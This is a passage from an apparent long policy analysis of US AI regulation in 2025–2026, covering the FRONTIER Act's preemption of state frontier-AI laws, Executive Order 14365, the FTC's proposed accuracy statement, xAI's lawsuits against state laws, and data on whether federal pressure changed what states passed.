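- Very large developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending, must also hire a federally licensed verification organisation. It judges whether a developer has reduced catastrophic risk enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh what remains.

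Illinois has no equivalent of the last duty, as its audit does not test the quality of the framework. Developers would also have to report stolen model weights even if nobody had been hurt, a requirement that California's negotiators removed from SB 53.

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final order would last 90 days, which the secretary could renew on a new finding. Each day of noncompliance could bring a $10 million penalty. No state official has a comparable power under the frontier laws.

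### What section 9(b) would displace

In exchange, section 9(b) would bar states from adopting or enforcing any requirement that imposes "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in three areas:

- **Risk transparency** covers what developers disclose about catastrophic risks, including their safety practices and test results.
- **Third-party auditing** covers outside checks on how developers manage those risks, and any access to models or documents that the checks require.
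- **Incident reporting** covers reports to governments about safety or security incidents and other events that bear on catastrophic harm.

The bill does not define "new", so it is unclear whether the three existing frontier laws would remain in force. If "new" means later than the federal act, they would, and states would only lose the power to add to them. If it means additional to what federal law requires, states would lose any provisions that go beyond the federal rules.

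The word's ordinary sense supports the first meaning. The clause bans enforcing laws as well as adopting them, which supports the second, though a ban on enforcement would also be useful against a state that passed a law in defiance of the act. The sponsors clearly intended the broader effect. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) described the clause as aimed at state frontier statutes and named all three. But a court would start with the words Congress enacted, and a sponsor's summary is weak evidence of what other members meant.

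Illinois's audit requirement would be a difficult case even under the narrower meaning. The legislature adopted it in 2026, but developers do not have to comply until 2028. If Congress passed the bill in 2027, a developer could argue that the audit was a new obligation, while Illinois could argue that the law was already in place. The bill might leave New York's act in force but override any later rules from the state's financial regulator.

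Section 9(c) lists four kinds of state law that the bill leaves alone:

- Laws that apply generally and do not target AI developers.
- Rules for the businesses and people who use AI systems, as long as these place no substantive duties on developers over how they build or release models.
- Laws specifically about protecting minors from harm caused by AI, including sexual content, self-harm, age checks and parental controls.
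- Rules on a state's own purchase and use of AI.

The clause on minors lacks the proviso about developers, so a state could regulate a chatbot company directly to protect children. The frontier bills that failed in Nebraska, Utah and Tennessee combined child protection and catastrophic risk in one plan. A court would have to split such a law, keeping the part on children and probably striking down the part on catastrophes.

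Some state powers fall outside the three areas. California's and Illinois's whistleblower protections would probably survive, which matters because the FRONTIER Act contains none. The June draft included such protections, and a LessWrong post, *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, called them the draft's best-designed provision. New York could probably still require developers to name their owners.

Section 9(b) does not expressly stop a state from banning the release of a dangerous model, the main provision of SB 1047, because such a ban is not a disclosure rule, an audit or an incident report. A developer would argue instead that the ban conflicts with the federal procedure for emergency orders and is therefore impliedly preempted. It is uncertain whether that argument would succeed, but leaving states free to ban releases would be an odd result for a bill meant to reassure developers.

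In other ways the bar on state laws is wider than the federal rules that justify it. Those rules apply only to models above 10^26 operations, but the bar covers catastrophic-risk disclosures about any AI model. A state could not require these disclosures for a smaller model made by distillation, even though no federal duty would apply to that model. The Commerce Department could raise the bill's thresholds by regulation but not lower them.

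The bar would also begin as soon as the bill became law, while developers would have at least a year before they needed a federal framework or audit. Americans for Responsible Innovation says a private market for checking developers does not yet exist and will probably take time to develop. The June draft's preemption would have ended after three years. Section 9 preempts laws on a narrower subject but has no end date.

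### From a ceiling to a floor

The changes won over some critics. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, said the narrower preemption and strong auditing rules should "inspire confidence", according to Capitol Releases. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and cosponsor, wanted a committee to consider the bill in September. He also wanted to add rules on containing AI models after a security incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face (Kelley 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*).

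Senators were meanwhile negotiating their own bill. Thune, Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, discussed requiring developers to design their models to prevent catastrophes and letting the government block the release of unsafe ones. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that the draft would also override state AI laws. The negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests. They had not published the bill's text by mid-September, so outsiders could not compare its preemption with section 9(b).

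Trahan changed her position on 19 November, two weeks after Democrats won the House. A new section-by-section description from her office called for "floor preemption", which would let states keep laws more protective than the federal standard.

The description does not amend H.R. 9925, whose introduced text still contains the bar on new obligations. The House does not appear to have voted on it in the first days of December. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and Trahan or another member will have to introduce a new one. A bill that set a floor would probably pass more easily in a Democratic House, but it would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. It would not create the single standard that his framework sought.

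### An audit and a chatbot law under each proposal

Two examples of state law illustrate the differences. Illinois requires annual audits of large frontier developers. A typical state chatbot law requires companies to check users' ages, block sexual content for minors and respond when a child talks about self-harm.

| Proposal | Illinois's audit | Chatbot law for minors |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, as the House passed it in 2025 | Suspended for ten years, with no federal audit | Suspended for ten years |
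| Three-year preemption, June 2026 draft | Probably displaced for three years, with federal auditing instead | Mostly survives |
| Ceiling, FRONTIER Act as its sponsors read it | Displaced with no end date, with a federal audit instead | Survives under the clause on minors |
| Floor, Trahan's November position | Survives if it is more protective than the federal audit | Survives |

The moratorium is the only proposal that would have stopped both laws, and it would not have replaced them. DLA Piper expected laws on companion chatbots to survive under the June draft because they regulate a product after its release. A chatbot law that dictated how a company trained the underlying model would have been less likely to survive. The FRONTIER Act removes that doubt for laws specifically about children.

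Under a ceiling, most of the companies that Illinois covers would still face an annual audit, because the federal bill requires one. Illinois's attorney general could opt in to receive the reports and help enforce the federal rules. But the two audit requirements cover slightly different companies. Suppose a developer had trained a frontier model, had $600 million in annual revenue and spent $300 million a year on AI. Illinois would require an audit because the developer's revenue exceeds $500 million. Under a ceiling, the developer would not have to be audited, because its AI spending over three years comes to $900 million, below the federal bill's $1 billion threshold.

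A developer with $100 million in revenue and $1 billion in annual spending would be subject to the federal audit but not to Illinois's.

This makes the floor hard to apply. Illinois's audit is more protective in the first developer's case and less protective in the second's. A court or an agency could compare the laws as a whole, or compare them provision by provision and keep the stricter rule each time. The second method preserves more protection but also more differences between states. Illinois has reduced the problem by agreeing to accept a federal standard whose audits are at least as strict.

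### The case for one national standard

Obernolte and Trahan argued in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* that the risks of AI "don't stop at state lines". A model trained in California could help someone attack a power grid in Ohio, whose residents had no vote on SB 53. Forty-seven states have no frontier law, so people there depend on rules that were written for residents of other states and could change without their consent.

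The federal government also has expertise that states lack. Judging whether a model would help someone build a nuclear weapon may require classified knowledge. Klobuchar wants any Senate agreement to require developers to test their models with government experts. The Commerce Department could order a company to stop using a model everywhere at once, whereas a state attorney general is mostly limited to seeking a fine after a violation.

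These are strong reasons for a federal law, but they do not by themselves justify a ceiling on state rules. Federal experts could test a model while Illinois still required an audit. The argument for a ceiling depends more on the cost of complying with different state rules, which is still modest for frontier developers.

A better argument for preemption is political. Republicans and companies that want a single standard may refuse to support strong federal duties without it. In that case, Congress would have to bar stricter state rules to get a licensed verification system and a power to stop dangerous models, neither of which any state has enacted. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how strict the federal rules are and how well officials enforce them.

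### The case for state authority

The FRONTIER Act would turn rules that states wrote into federal law. It takes much of its definition of catastrophic risk from the state laws, including the figures of 50 people and $1 billion. It also adopts their requirements for safety frameworks and incident reports, and adds an annual audit much like Illinois's. If the moratorium had passed in 2025, no state could have enforced such a law, and Congress would have had less state legislation to draw on.

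State experimentation is still useful because nobody knows which rules work. Shortly after the moratorium failed, the Carnegie Endowment compared three state frontier bills and concluded from their differences that the debate over what should come next was unsettled. It remains unsettled because the first audits under Illinois's law are more than a year away. A permanent federal ceiling on state rules would stop states from testing alternatives, and Congress has been slow to pass any AI law, so it would probably be slow to correct a flawed one.

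Relying on a single federal regulator is also risky because its failure could weaken oversight nationwide. The FRONTIER Act gives most of the work to a new Commerce Department official appointed by the secretary, so an administration that disliked regulation could write weak rules or neglect them. State attorneys general could enforce the federal rules but not strengthen them. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* adds that Congress would take a risk by displacing named state laws when its own version might not survive review.

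One response is to preempt state laws only once federal rules are working. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants preemption to be narrow and conditional, and wants the government to assess developers until licensed private organisations are ready to do so. State duties could then continue until the federal ones took effect, which would close the gap in the FRONTIER Act's timetable.

### Would SB 53 be strong enough as a ceiling?

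SB 53 would be an attractive basis for a national standard because the leading developers already comply with it. But many of its weaknesses would matter more in a federal law that barred states from going further. States can now add to SB 53's requirements, as New York did with a shorter deadline and Illinois with an audit. If Congress made those requirements the maximum, both additions would disappear and no state could restore them.

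Carson's complaint about the June draft was a version of this argument. The argument is weaker against the FRONTIER Act, which has its own audit, requires reports of stolen weights and allows fines for each day of a violation. It would apply fully to a "minimally burdensome" standard that only copied California's disclosure rules.

If the same text set only a minimum standard, it would clearly improve on current law. It would extend California's protections to the 47 states without a frontier law and leave New York's deadline and Illinois's audit requirement in force. Companies that already follow California's rules would face little extra cost.

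## Executive orders, agencies and lawsuits against state AI laws

President Trump has also tried to weaken state AI laws without waiting for Congress. Executive Order 14365, which he signed on 11 December 2025, assigned tasks to the Justice Department, the Commerce Department and two independent agencies. The administration has since joined a lawsuit against Colorado, backed another against Minnesota, drafted a policy statement and lobbied Republican legislators.

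### What Executive Order 14365 requires

In the order, published as the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Trump complained that a patchwork of 50 regulatory regimes is hard on start-ups, that some state laws force companies to build ideological bias into their models, and that some reach beyond the state's own borders. The only state law he singled out was Colorado's AI Act, which concerned discrimination, not catastrophic risk.

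**The AI Litigation Task Force** exists only to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the administration's policy. Attorney General Pam Bondi created it on 9 January 2026, a day before the deadline, according to JD Supra's *Navigating the Emerging Federal-State AI Showdown* (2026). Its members come from the Justice Department's senior offices, and it consults David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, about which laws to challenge.

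It is hard to tell what the task force has done. *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Justice Department's press statement on its first case against a state AI law did not mention the task force. Dille reports that the department's other AI task force, which dates from November 2026, coordinates the department's own enforcement cases involving AI and is its main link to a White House body called the Super Intelligence Force.

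**The Commerce Department** had 90 days, until 11 March 2026, to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. The list had to include, at a minimum, laws that make models alter truthful outputs and laws that may force companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. The second category could include the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois, which mostly require companies to disclose information. Cooper and colleagues found that the department had not released the list by 29 April.

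That delay held up two other parts of the order. One is a condition on BEAD, the federal broadband programme, under which states with laws on the list would lose their "non-deployment" funds, roughly the money left over after a state has paid to build its networks. The condition applies only as far as federal law allows, and a state cannot lose money under it until Commerce names one of its laws.

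The other is a task for the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). Within 90 days of the list's publication, its chair must open a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. This part of the order is the most directly relevant to frontier laws, because such a standard could displace state rules on safety frameworks and incident reports. But the FCC regulates communications, and it would have to show that Congress gave it authority over AI developers. Its attempt to ban state net-neutrality rules failed because it lacked that kind of authority.

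Trump also told every federal agency to review its discretionary grants. An agency may decide to fund only states that have no conflicting AI law, or that sign a binding agreement not to enforce such a law while they receive the money.

Finally, Trump asked his advisers for a legislative recommendation, which the White House sent to Congress in March 2026.

### The exceptions are narrower than they look

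The order makes exceptions for state child safety protections, most state rules on data centres and computing infrastructure, rules on a state's own purchase and use of AI, and "other topics as shall be determined". Senator Tanya Storer cited the child safety exception when she promoted her frontier AI bill in Nebraska.

However, the list of exceptions limits only what Trump's advisers may ask Congress to preempt. The sections on lawsuits, the Commerce review and broadband money contain no such exceptions, so the task force could sue over a child-safety law even after the White House had asked Congress to preserve it. Storer's argument was therefore politically sound, but the exception would not have protected her bill legally.

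### The Federal Trade Commission's theory

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had until March to explain when its governing statute overrides state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models. In July it published a proposal, *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which it had approved 2–0. Comments closed on 31 July, and the FTC does not appear to have adopted a final version.

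Section 5 of the FTC Act bans deceptive business practices. Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains how the commission gets from that ban to preemption:

1. AI companies have told customers, explicitly or implicitly, that their systems try to give the answer the user asked for, as accurately as the technology allows.
2. A company that deliberately steers a model toward some other goal without saying so, such as correcting for historical injustices, deceives those customers. Ordinary mistakes by a model do not count.
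3. If a state law requires that kind of steering, it requires conduct that federal law forbids, so the state law is impliedly preempted.

The third step is the weak point. The commission accepts that a company can avoid deception by telling users, prominently and repeatedly, what its system is designed to do. A company could therefore comply with both governments by obeying a state's discrimination law and telling its users so. Arnold & Porter suggests the commission might answer that laws like Colorado's still obstruct the purpose of the FTC Act. On this view, such laws make hidden distortion more likely because they push developers to alter outputs in ways that are hard to disclose fully.

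Many critics deny that the commission has this power. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation argue in *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026) that Section 5 does not authorise such a statement, and that the commission cannot override state AI laws on its own when Congress has left them in place. TechFreedom (2026), a technology policy group, cited a federal court's view that the FTC Act "has long enjoyed a cooperative relationship with state laws". It also quoted the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, who had said that agencies go too far when they use a supposedly nonbinding statement to announce "de facto rules".

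Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement*, is more sympathetic. He writes that consumers who rely on AI for important decisions deserve to know if a system pursues objectives they would not expect, but says other parts of the proposal depart significantly from the commission's usual analysis.

The objection to the commission's power looks right. The FTC Act has no clause preempting state law, so the commission would have to persuade a court that a particular state law conflicts with the act.

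The commission's example was also awkward because, as Sequeira reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026), Colorado had repealed the rules in question by the time the proposal appeared. The commission argues that the replacement law raises similar concerns, because a developer could still be liable when a customer's use of its product leads to discrimination. But the replacement divides liability by fault and generally protects a developer whose customer used the product in unintended ways, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

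Even if courts accepted the theory, it would barely affect frontier laws. Publishing a safety framework or reporting a stolen model does not change a model's output. To follow its framework, a developer might train its model to refuse help with a biological weapon, but few customers could claim they reasonably expected that help.

### Colorado's 2024 act and its delays

Colorado's AI Act, SB 24-205, was the first broad state law on AI. Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed it in May 2024. It applied to "high-risk" systems, meaning those that made or substantially influenced decisions about matters like jobs, housing, loans and education. Developers and the businesses that used their systems had to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, including unintended differences in how a system affected people of different races or sexes.

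Technology companies thought Colorado's AI law too strict and consumer advocates thought it too weak, according to KUNC's *Colorado's AI compromise would drop requirement* (2026). Lawmakers, the governor and the industry agreed to change it before it took effect. When Governor Polis signed the act, he complained of its "complex compliance regime", and he worried about Colorado "going it alone" (Denver Gazette, 2026). He later supported the federal moratorium on state AI laws, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026).

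The attorney general, Phil Weiser, also criticized the act, which he would have had to enforce. In August 2025 he called it "really problematic" and said it needed fixing, according to the Rocky Mountain Voice, a local news site.

Legislators and business groups failed to agree on changes in the 2025 session or in a special session that summer, so legislators instead moved the start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026. Polis then convened a working group of technology companies and consumer advocates, which published a draft replacement on 17 March 2026.

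### The lawsuit and the replacement

Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado over its AI law on 9 April. It argued that the law compelled speech, regulated business outside the state, was too vague to follow, and denied companies equal protection. On 24 April the Justice Department moved to join the case, the first time it had intervened against a state's AI rules, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

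The department took up only the equal protection claim. It argued that the act compelled discrimination, because a developer could avoid unequal results only by treating people differently according to race or sex, and also permitted discrimination by exempting systems meant to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. Assistant Attorney General Harmeet Dhillon said in the Justice Department (2026) announcement that such laws made companies "infect their products with woke DEI ideology".

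No court has ruled on these claims. Weiser, xAI and the Justice Department jointly asked the court to pause the case because the legislature might replace the act (motion quoted in StateScoop, 2026). The judge agreed on 27 April and barred Weiser from enforcing the act in the meantime (Chung, 2026, *Minute Order*).

Legislators introduced the replacement, SB 26-189, on 1 May. The Senate passed it on 7 May and the House on 9 May, according to Proskauer's *Major developments put Colorado's AI law on ice ahead of implementation* (2026). LawFuel reports votes of 34 to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House. Polis signed it on 14 May.

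| | 2024 act | 2026 replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to prevent discrimination | Reasonable care, for developers and businesses using AI | None in the act, but existing discrimination laws still apply |
| Risk management | Formal programmes and impact assessments | None |
| Developers' disclosures | How they trained the system and its risks of discrimination | Intended uses, kinds of training data, known limits and risks |
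| Notice to the people affected | When AI plays a part in an important decision | Before use, with an explanation within 30 days if the decision goes against them |
| Start date | February 2026, later June 2026 | January 2027 |

People who receive an unfavourable decision can also correct inaccurate data and ask a human to reconsider, where that is commercially reasonable. Only the attorney general can enforce the new law. Until 2030, companies will normally get 60 days to fix a violation first.

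The bill's sponsors said that repealing the old act would make the lawsuit moot, according to Axios' *Colorado lawmakers introduce new AI rules* (2026). That may have been optimistic, because the court's order also covers any replacement passed in the same session. The order lets xAI ask for an injunction up to 28 days after Colorado finishes its implementing rules. Davis Wright Tremaine gave the deadline as 11 June, but the 28 days run from the final rules, not from the new law, and the attorney general has until January 2027 to write some of those rules.

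Under the order, Weiser cannot act on any violation that occurs before the court rules on xAI's request or in the two weeks after it rules. If the order stands, the new law could take effect in January with nobody able to enforce it.

### Why Colorado retreated

The lawsuits probably had little effect on the content of the new law. Polis's working group published its draft more than three weeks before xAI sued, and Axios reported that the bill reflected many of the group's recommendations. Proskauer sees "some resemblance" between the draft and the bill. The most important change, from managing risks to notifying consumers, was already in the draft.

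The suits may have sped up the vote. After two years of failed talks, the bill passed both chambers in just over a week, and the National Law Review attributes the effort partly to pressure from the Trump administration. But legislators had to hurry anyway, because the session ended in mid-May and the old act was due to take effect on 30 June. The pause in the lawsuit could even have reduced the urgency, since Weiser had promised not to enforce the old act.

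Other federal pressure is harder to rule out. Trump singled out Colorado and threatened states' broadband money in December 2025, while the working group was preparing its draft. But Polis had formed the group in October, and he had wanted changes since he signed the act.

Colorado would probably have passed a similar rewrite of its AI act even if nobody had sued. Local industry and the governor's doubts explain more of the change, though the two are hard to separate because Polis largely shared the industry's objections. The failures of 2025 suggest that the industry was not strong enough to rewrite the act alone. Polis gave it a forum in which consumer advocates also had to agree, which produced a text both sides could tolerate. Axios' *Colorado lawmakers send new AI bill to the governor* (2026) quotes Robert Rodriguez, the Democratic majority leader who sponsored both laws, as saying,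 "Everybody lost and everybody won."

### Pressure on Utah, Nebraska and Tennessee

The administration could influence Republican legislators, who had their own reasons not to defy the president, without a lawsuit. In early 2026 it objected to frontier AI bills that had not yet passed. Safety advocates were promoting similar bills in Utah, Nebraska and Tennessee.

The clearest case is Utah, where the White House opposed Representative Doug Fiefia's HB 286 despite its child-safety provisions. News From The States described the White House as having blocked the bill. Fiefia withdrew it but has said he will bring it back. The bill had polled well, so it probably didn't fail for lack of public support.

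Tennessee legislators narrowed their bill after feedback from the White House, according to StateScoop, but it still did not become law. The trade association NetChoice also lobbied against it, so it is hard to say who stopped it.

The White House's influence is hardest to isolate in Nebraska, because legislators there could instead pass the narrower chatbot bill that Google supported. A chatbot act became law in April, and Storer's LB 1083 died days later. Industry's preference for the narrower bill would be enough to explain that result.

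This pressure worked on particular bills but did not stop states from regulating AI more generally. Six months after Trump's order, states were increasingly doing what he had warned them against, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

### xAI's suits against Minnesota and California

xAI has brought at least two other cases against state AI laws. On 27 July 2026 it challenged a Minnesota ban on "nudification", the use of AI to add realistic nudity to someone's picture, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. The company argued that the ban violated the First Amendment. The Justice Department filed in support of xAI in August, according to Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*.

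The trial judge refused to block the law. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* (2026) explains that xAI had waited nearly three months after the governor signed it and sued only days before it took effect, which suggested that the harm was not urgent. The judge did not discuss whether the law was constitutional. xAI appealed, and by early October an appeals court had temporarily blocked the law, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026).

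The California case is more relevant to frontier laws. In December 2025 xAI sued over AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. The trial court denied a preliminary injunction. When Cooper and colleagues wrote in April, the case was before the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states.

### Would the frontier laws survive in court?

Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm that fought New York's RAISE Act, has promoted the dormant Commerce Clause as an argument against state rules on AI development. The firm contends that a state that regulates how companies build models imposes costs on developers and users nationwide, and that these can outweigh the benefits within the state. xAI made a similar claim against Colorado, and Trump's order lists interstate commerce first among the grounds for suing states, but the Justice Department's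 complaint against Colorado did not raise the issue.

The frontier laws look fairly safe from this argument because they apply equally to local and outside companies. California's law falls heavily on developers based in the state, so it can hardly be meant to protect local business. Since the Supreme Court's 2023 pork decision, a challenger cannot win merely by showing that a state law affects how firms operate elsewhere.

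The remaining step is to compare the laws' costs and benefits. The costs are mostly paperwork, and the three laws are similar enough for developers to do much of it once. A challenger could reply that the benefits are speculative, because nobody can show that publishing a framework has prevented a catastrophe. Illinois's audit requirement is easier to challenge than the other duties because it costs more and no other state has one. The challenge would also be stronger if many states passed conflicting rules.

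**The First Amendment** is probably the more serious threat. In opposing the FTC's proposal, Public Knowledge and its co-authors argue that designing a model is a form of expression. They rely on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court treated social media platforms' choices about what to display as protected speech. A developer could use the same reasoning against a state. Frontier laws also make companies publish their own judgements about catastrophic risk, which are closer to opinion than a list of ingredients is.

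States can reasonably reply that the laws require a company to describe its safety practices without dictating its conclusions. Companies can also redact sensitive details, and incident reports go to officials, not to the public. The three groups themselves say that some transparency rules would be more likely to survive than the FTC's proposal, which would have the government judge the accuracy of models' output.

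The AB 2013 appeal may give the best early indication of how SB 53 would fare in court. If California loses, SB 53 will be vulnerable too, because the Ninth Circuit's decisions bind the federal courts in California. A win would help the state less, since the training data summary required by AB 2013 is more factual than the risk assessment required by SB 53.

The administration's position on compelled speech is awkward. Trump's order treats some state disclosure laws as possible First Amendment violations, while the FTC's proposal would pressure companies to post prominent notices about their models' aims. The FTC can argue that it is only correcting a misleading impression, but a company that disagrees about what its customers expect would still have to publish the government's version or risk prosecution.

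xAI's other claims against Colorado fit frontier laws poorly. A vagueness challenge would have been stronger against the original RAISE Act, which banned releases that created an "unreasonable risk", than against the amended one. The equal protection claim depended on provisions about race and sex, which the frontier laws do not have.

### No known suit against SB 53, RAISE or SB 315

As of early December 2026, neither the Justice Department nor any company appears to have sued over the frontier laws in California, New York or Illinois. The laws may still be vulnerable to a constitutional challenge, because other reasons explain the lack of lawsuits just as well. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois law, and a company that fights a duty to publish its safety practices may look as if it has something to hide. New York's and Illinois's laws have not yet taken effect, and California's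 fines are small for the companies they apply to.

xAI is the most plausible challenger. It has sued three states over AI laws, and its Grok-3 is above the compute threshold in all three frontier laws. But the Minnesota ruling shows the cost of waiting. A company that wants a court to block New York's law before it starts on 1 January 2027 has less than a month left, and it would have to explain why it did not sue after Hochul signed the final text in March.

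## Whether federal pressure changed what states pass

The Trump administration has not overturned any state's frontier AI law, but lawmakers may still have dropped or softened bills to avoid a fight with it. One way to check is to compare what states passed before and after the December 2025 executive order. Another is to look at when lawmakers cut each safety provision, since federal pressure cannot explain cuts made before that pressure began.

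### Almost as many laws from fewer states

New York University's Center on Technology Policy counts state AI laws every year. Its director, Brennen, compared the first half of 2026 with the same period of 2025.

| | By 1 July 2025 | By 1 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI laws enacted | 121 | 109 |
| States that had enacted one | 39 | 29 |
| Data-centre laws enacted | 27 | 28 |

The number of AI laws fell by 10 percent and the number of states passing them fell by about a quarter, so the states that did legislate passed more laws on average. Brennen tentatively suggests that the federal campaign reduced the number of states involved without much reducing the number of laws. The 2026 figures were also incomplete, since ten of the 21 states without a new AI law were still in session in July. The 2025 totals had grown to 159 laws in 46 states by the end of that year.

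A simpler explanation for much of the drop, which Brennen does not discuss, is that the legislatures of Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota had no regular session in 2026. Texas alone enacted 12 AI laws in 2025, which equals the entire fall in the national count, though the two figures may use different definitions of an AI law. Apart from those four states and the ten still in session, seven states met and adjourned without passing anything on AI, compared with four that passed nothing in all of 2025. The difference would grow if some of the ten also finished the year without a law, but so far federal pressure could explain the lack of new AI laws in only a few states.

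### Party and broadband money explain little

Republican legislators have more reason than Democrats to avoid a quarrel with Trump, so his opposition should have had the most effect in Republican states. By July, 14 of the 23 Republican trifectas (61 percent) and 11 of the 16 Democratic ones (69 percent) had passed an AI law. But three of the Republican trifectas, Texas, Montana and North Dakota, have no session in 2026. Without them, the Republican share is 14 of 20, or 70 percent, about the same as the Democratic share.

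The threat to withhold broadband money should have worked best on states with the most to lose. States with a new AI law did have less BEAD funding on average ($742.2 million) than states without one ($920.9 million), but a single large state can shift these averages considerably. Brennen calculated how they would change if California passed an AI law, as it did in September. The averages become $779.6 million for states with a law and $873.7 million for the rest. (His article swaps these two figures, as recalculating them from the July averages shows.) Leaving out the four states with no session, including Texas, which has the largest allocation in the country, narrows the gap to roughly $30 million.

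The funding threat was also vague. The Commerce Department's list of "onerous" laws was overdue, so legislators could not tell which bills would put money at risk.

These comparisons can reveal whether pressure affected some kinds of state more than others. They would miss pressure that discouraged every state equally.

### Chatbots and data centres replaced discrimination rules

The subjects of state AI laws changed more than their number. In 2025 only California and New York passed laws on companion chatbots. In 2026 legislators introduced more than 100 bills on the subject and had enacted 14 by July. Most of the new laws build on the California and New York laws, but Republican-backed bills were more likely to include strong age checks and parental oversight.

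The number of data-centre laws barely grew, but their content changed. For about 15 years states had done little except offer data centres tax breaks. In 2026 Oklahoma passed a law requiring large electricity users to pay for the equipment that serves them, Idaho limited where data centres can buy cooling water, and Washington withdrew a tax exemption. Maine's legislature passed a moratorium on data-centre development, but the governor vetoed it.

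Broad rules against algorithmic discrimination almost vanished over the same months, most visibly in Colorado. Illinois was the only state to pass a new frontier law.

This pattern closely resembles Trump's order, which exempted child safety and data centres but not discrimination rules or frontier laws. Brennen thinks the order may have influenced what states regulated, partly by showing legislators which subjects were unlikely to draw federal opposition. But he points out that topics vary from year to year and that child safety and data centres would probably have attracted attention anyway.

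The second point is convincing. The first two companion-chatbot laws date from 2025, after families had begun to blame chatbots for teenagers' suicides, and the NYU centre had predicted that chatbots would be the busiest area of 2026. Data centres were unpopular with voters of both parties. States also passed laws on subjects with no exemption. At least six states, including Republican Iowa and Democratic Washington, restricted health insurers' use of AI, and Connecticut and Nebraska regulated AI-driven pricing. Legislators choosing subjects to please the White House would have had little reason to pick those.

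The share of AI laws with sponsors from both parties barely changed, from 32 percent in 2025 to 31 percent in 2026. Republican and Democratic states were taking up the same subjects separately, which fits shared public concern at least as well as a signal from the federal government.

Discrimination rules also began to decline before the order. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan found that bills covering AI across the whole economy were already somewhat rare in the previous legislative term. California's AB 1018 would have regulated automated decisions about jobs, housing and school admissions. In September 2025, three months before the order, the bill's author delayed it for talks with Governor Newsom and more than 70 opponents, LAist reported.

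The bill returned in August 2026 without its impact assessments or third-party audits, according to *Automated decision systems legislation reactivated* (2026) by OCBC, an Orange County business group that still opposed the bill. GovBuddy (2026), a bill tracker, shows that the bill was waiting for a Senate floor vote on 30 August, the day before the session ended, and records no later vote.

### California's laws of September 2026

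California is the largest test of whether the order discouraged a state that was already active. Newsom signed the main AI bills on 9, 10 and 30 September.

The first batch concerned auditors. SB 813 sets out how an organisation can become a state-recognised verifier of AI systems. The scheme is voluntary, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors by January 2029 and bars anyone unregistered from auditing compliance with state law, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both bills because it expected a separate Californian regime to add to fragmentation. OpenAI supported both.

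Neither law restores the requirement that frontier developers hire an auditor, which legislators cut from SB 53. But they do address one of the main objections to it, that the auditing industry was too young. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) counts California as the third state with a law on independent verification, after Connecticut and Virginia, although McNerney called SB 813 the first law of its kind.

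The second batch contained 13 child-safety bills. The most important for AI was SB 1119, named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after using ChatGPT. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that operators of companion chatbots must limit how long minors can talk to the chatbots and alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) describes SB 1119 as the only American law that requires these operators to assess the risks to children and undergo independent child-safety audits. A child who suffers actual harm from a violation can sue.

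California accepted mandatory audits and private lawsuits for chatbots within a year of passing SB 53, a frontier law with neither. The chatbot bill, SB 1119, had advantages that SB 53 lacked, including an identifiable victim and OpenAI's support. The order also exempted child safety, though that exemption cannot explain the rest of the package.

The third batch dealt mainly with work and health care. SB 947 forbids employers to rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. Other laws require developers of clinical software to take reasonable steps against bias, and require companies that make synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders, according to *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), from the Governor of California. Frontier laws are meant to prevent catastrophes such as the use of AI to make a biological weapon. The DNA law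 addresses the same risk, but it regulates the supplier of the material instead of the AI developer.

The timing of Newsom's decisions is hard to reconcile with a chilling effect from the executive order. In 2025, before the order, he vetoed AB 1064, a chatbot bill that EPIC described as having more substantial limits than the one he signed, and an earlier version of SB 947. In 2026, with the order in force, he signed SB 947 and SB 1119.

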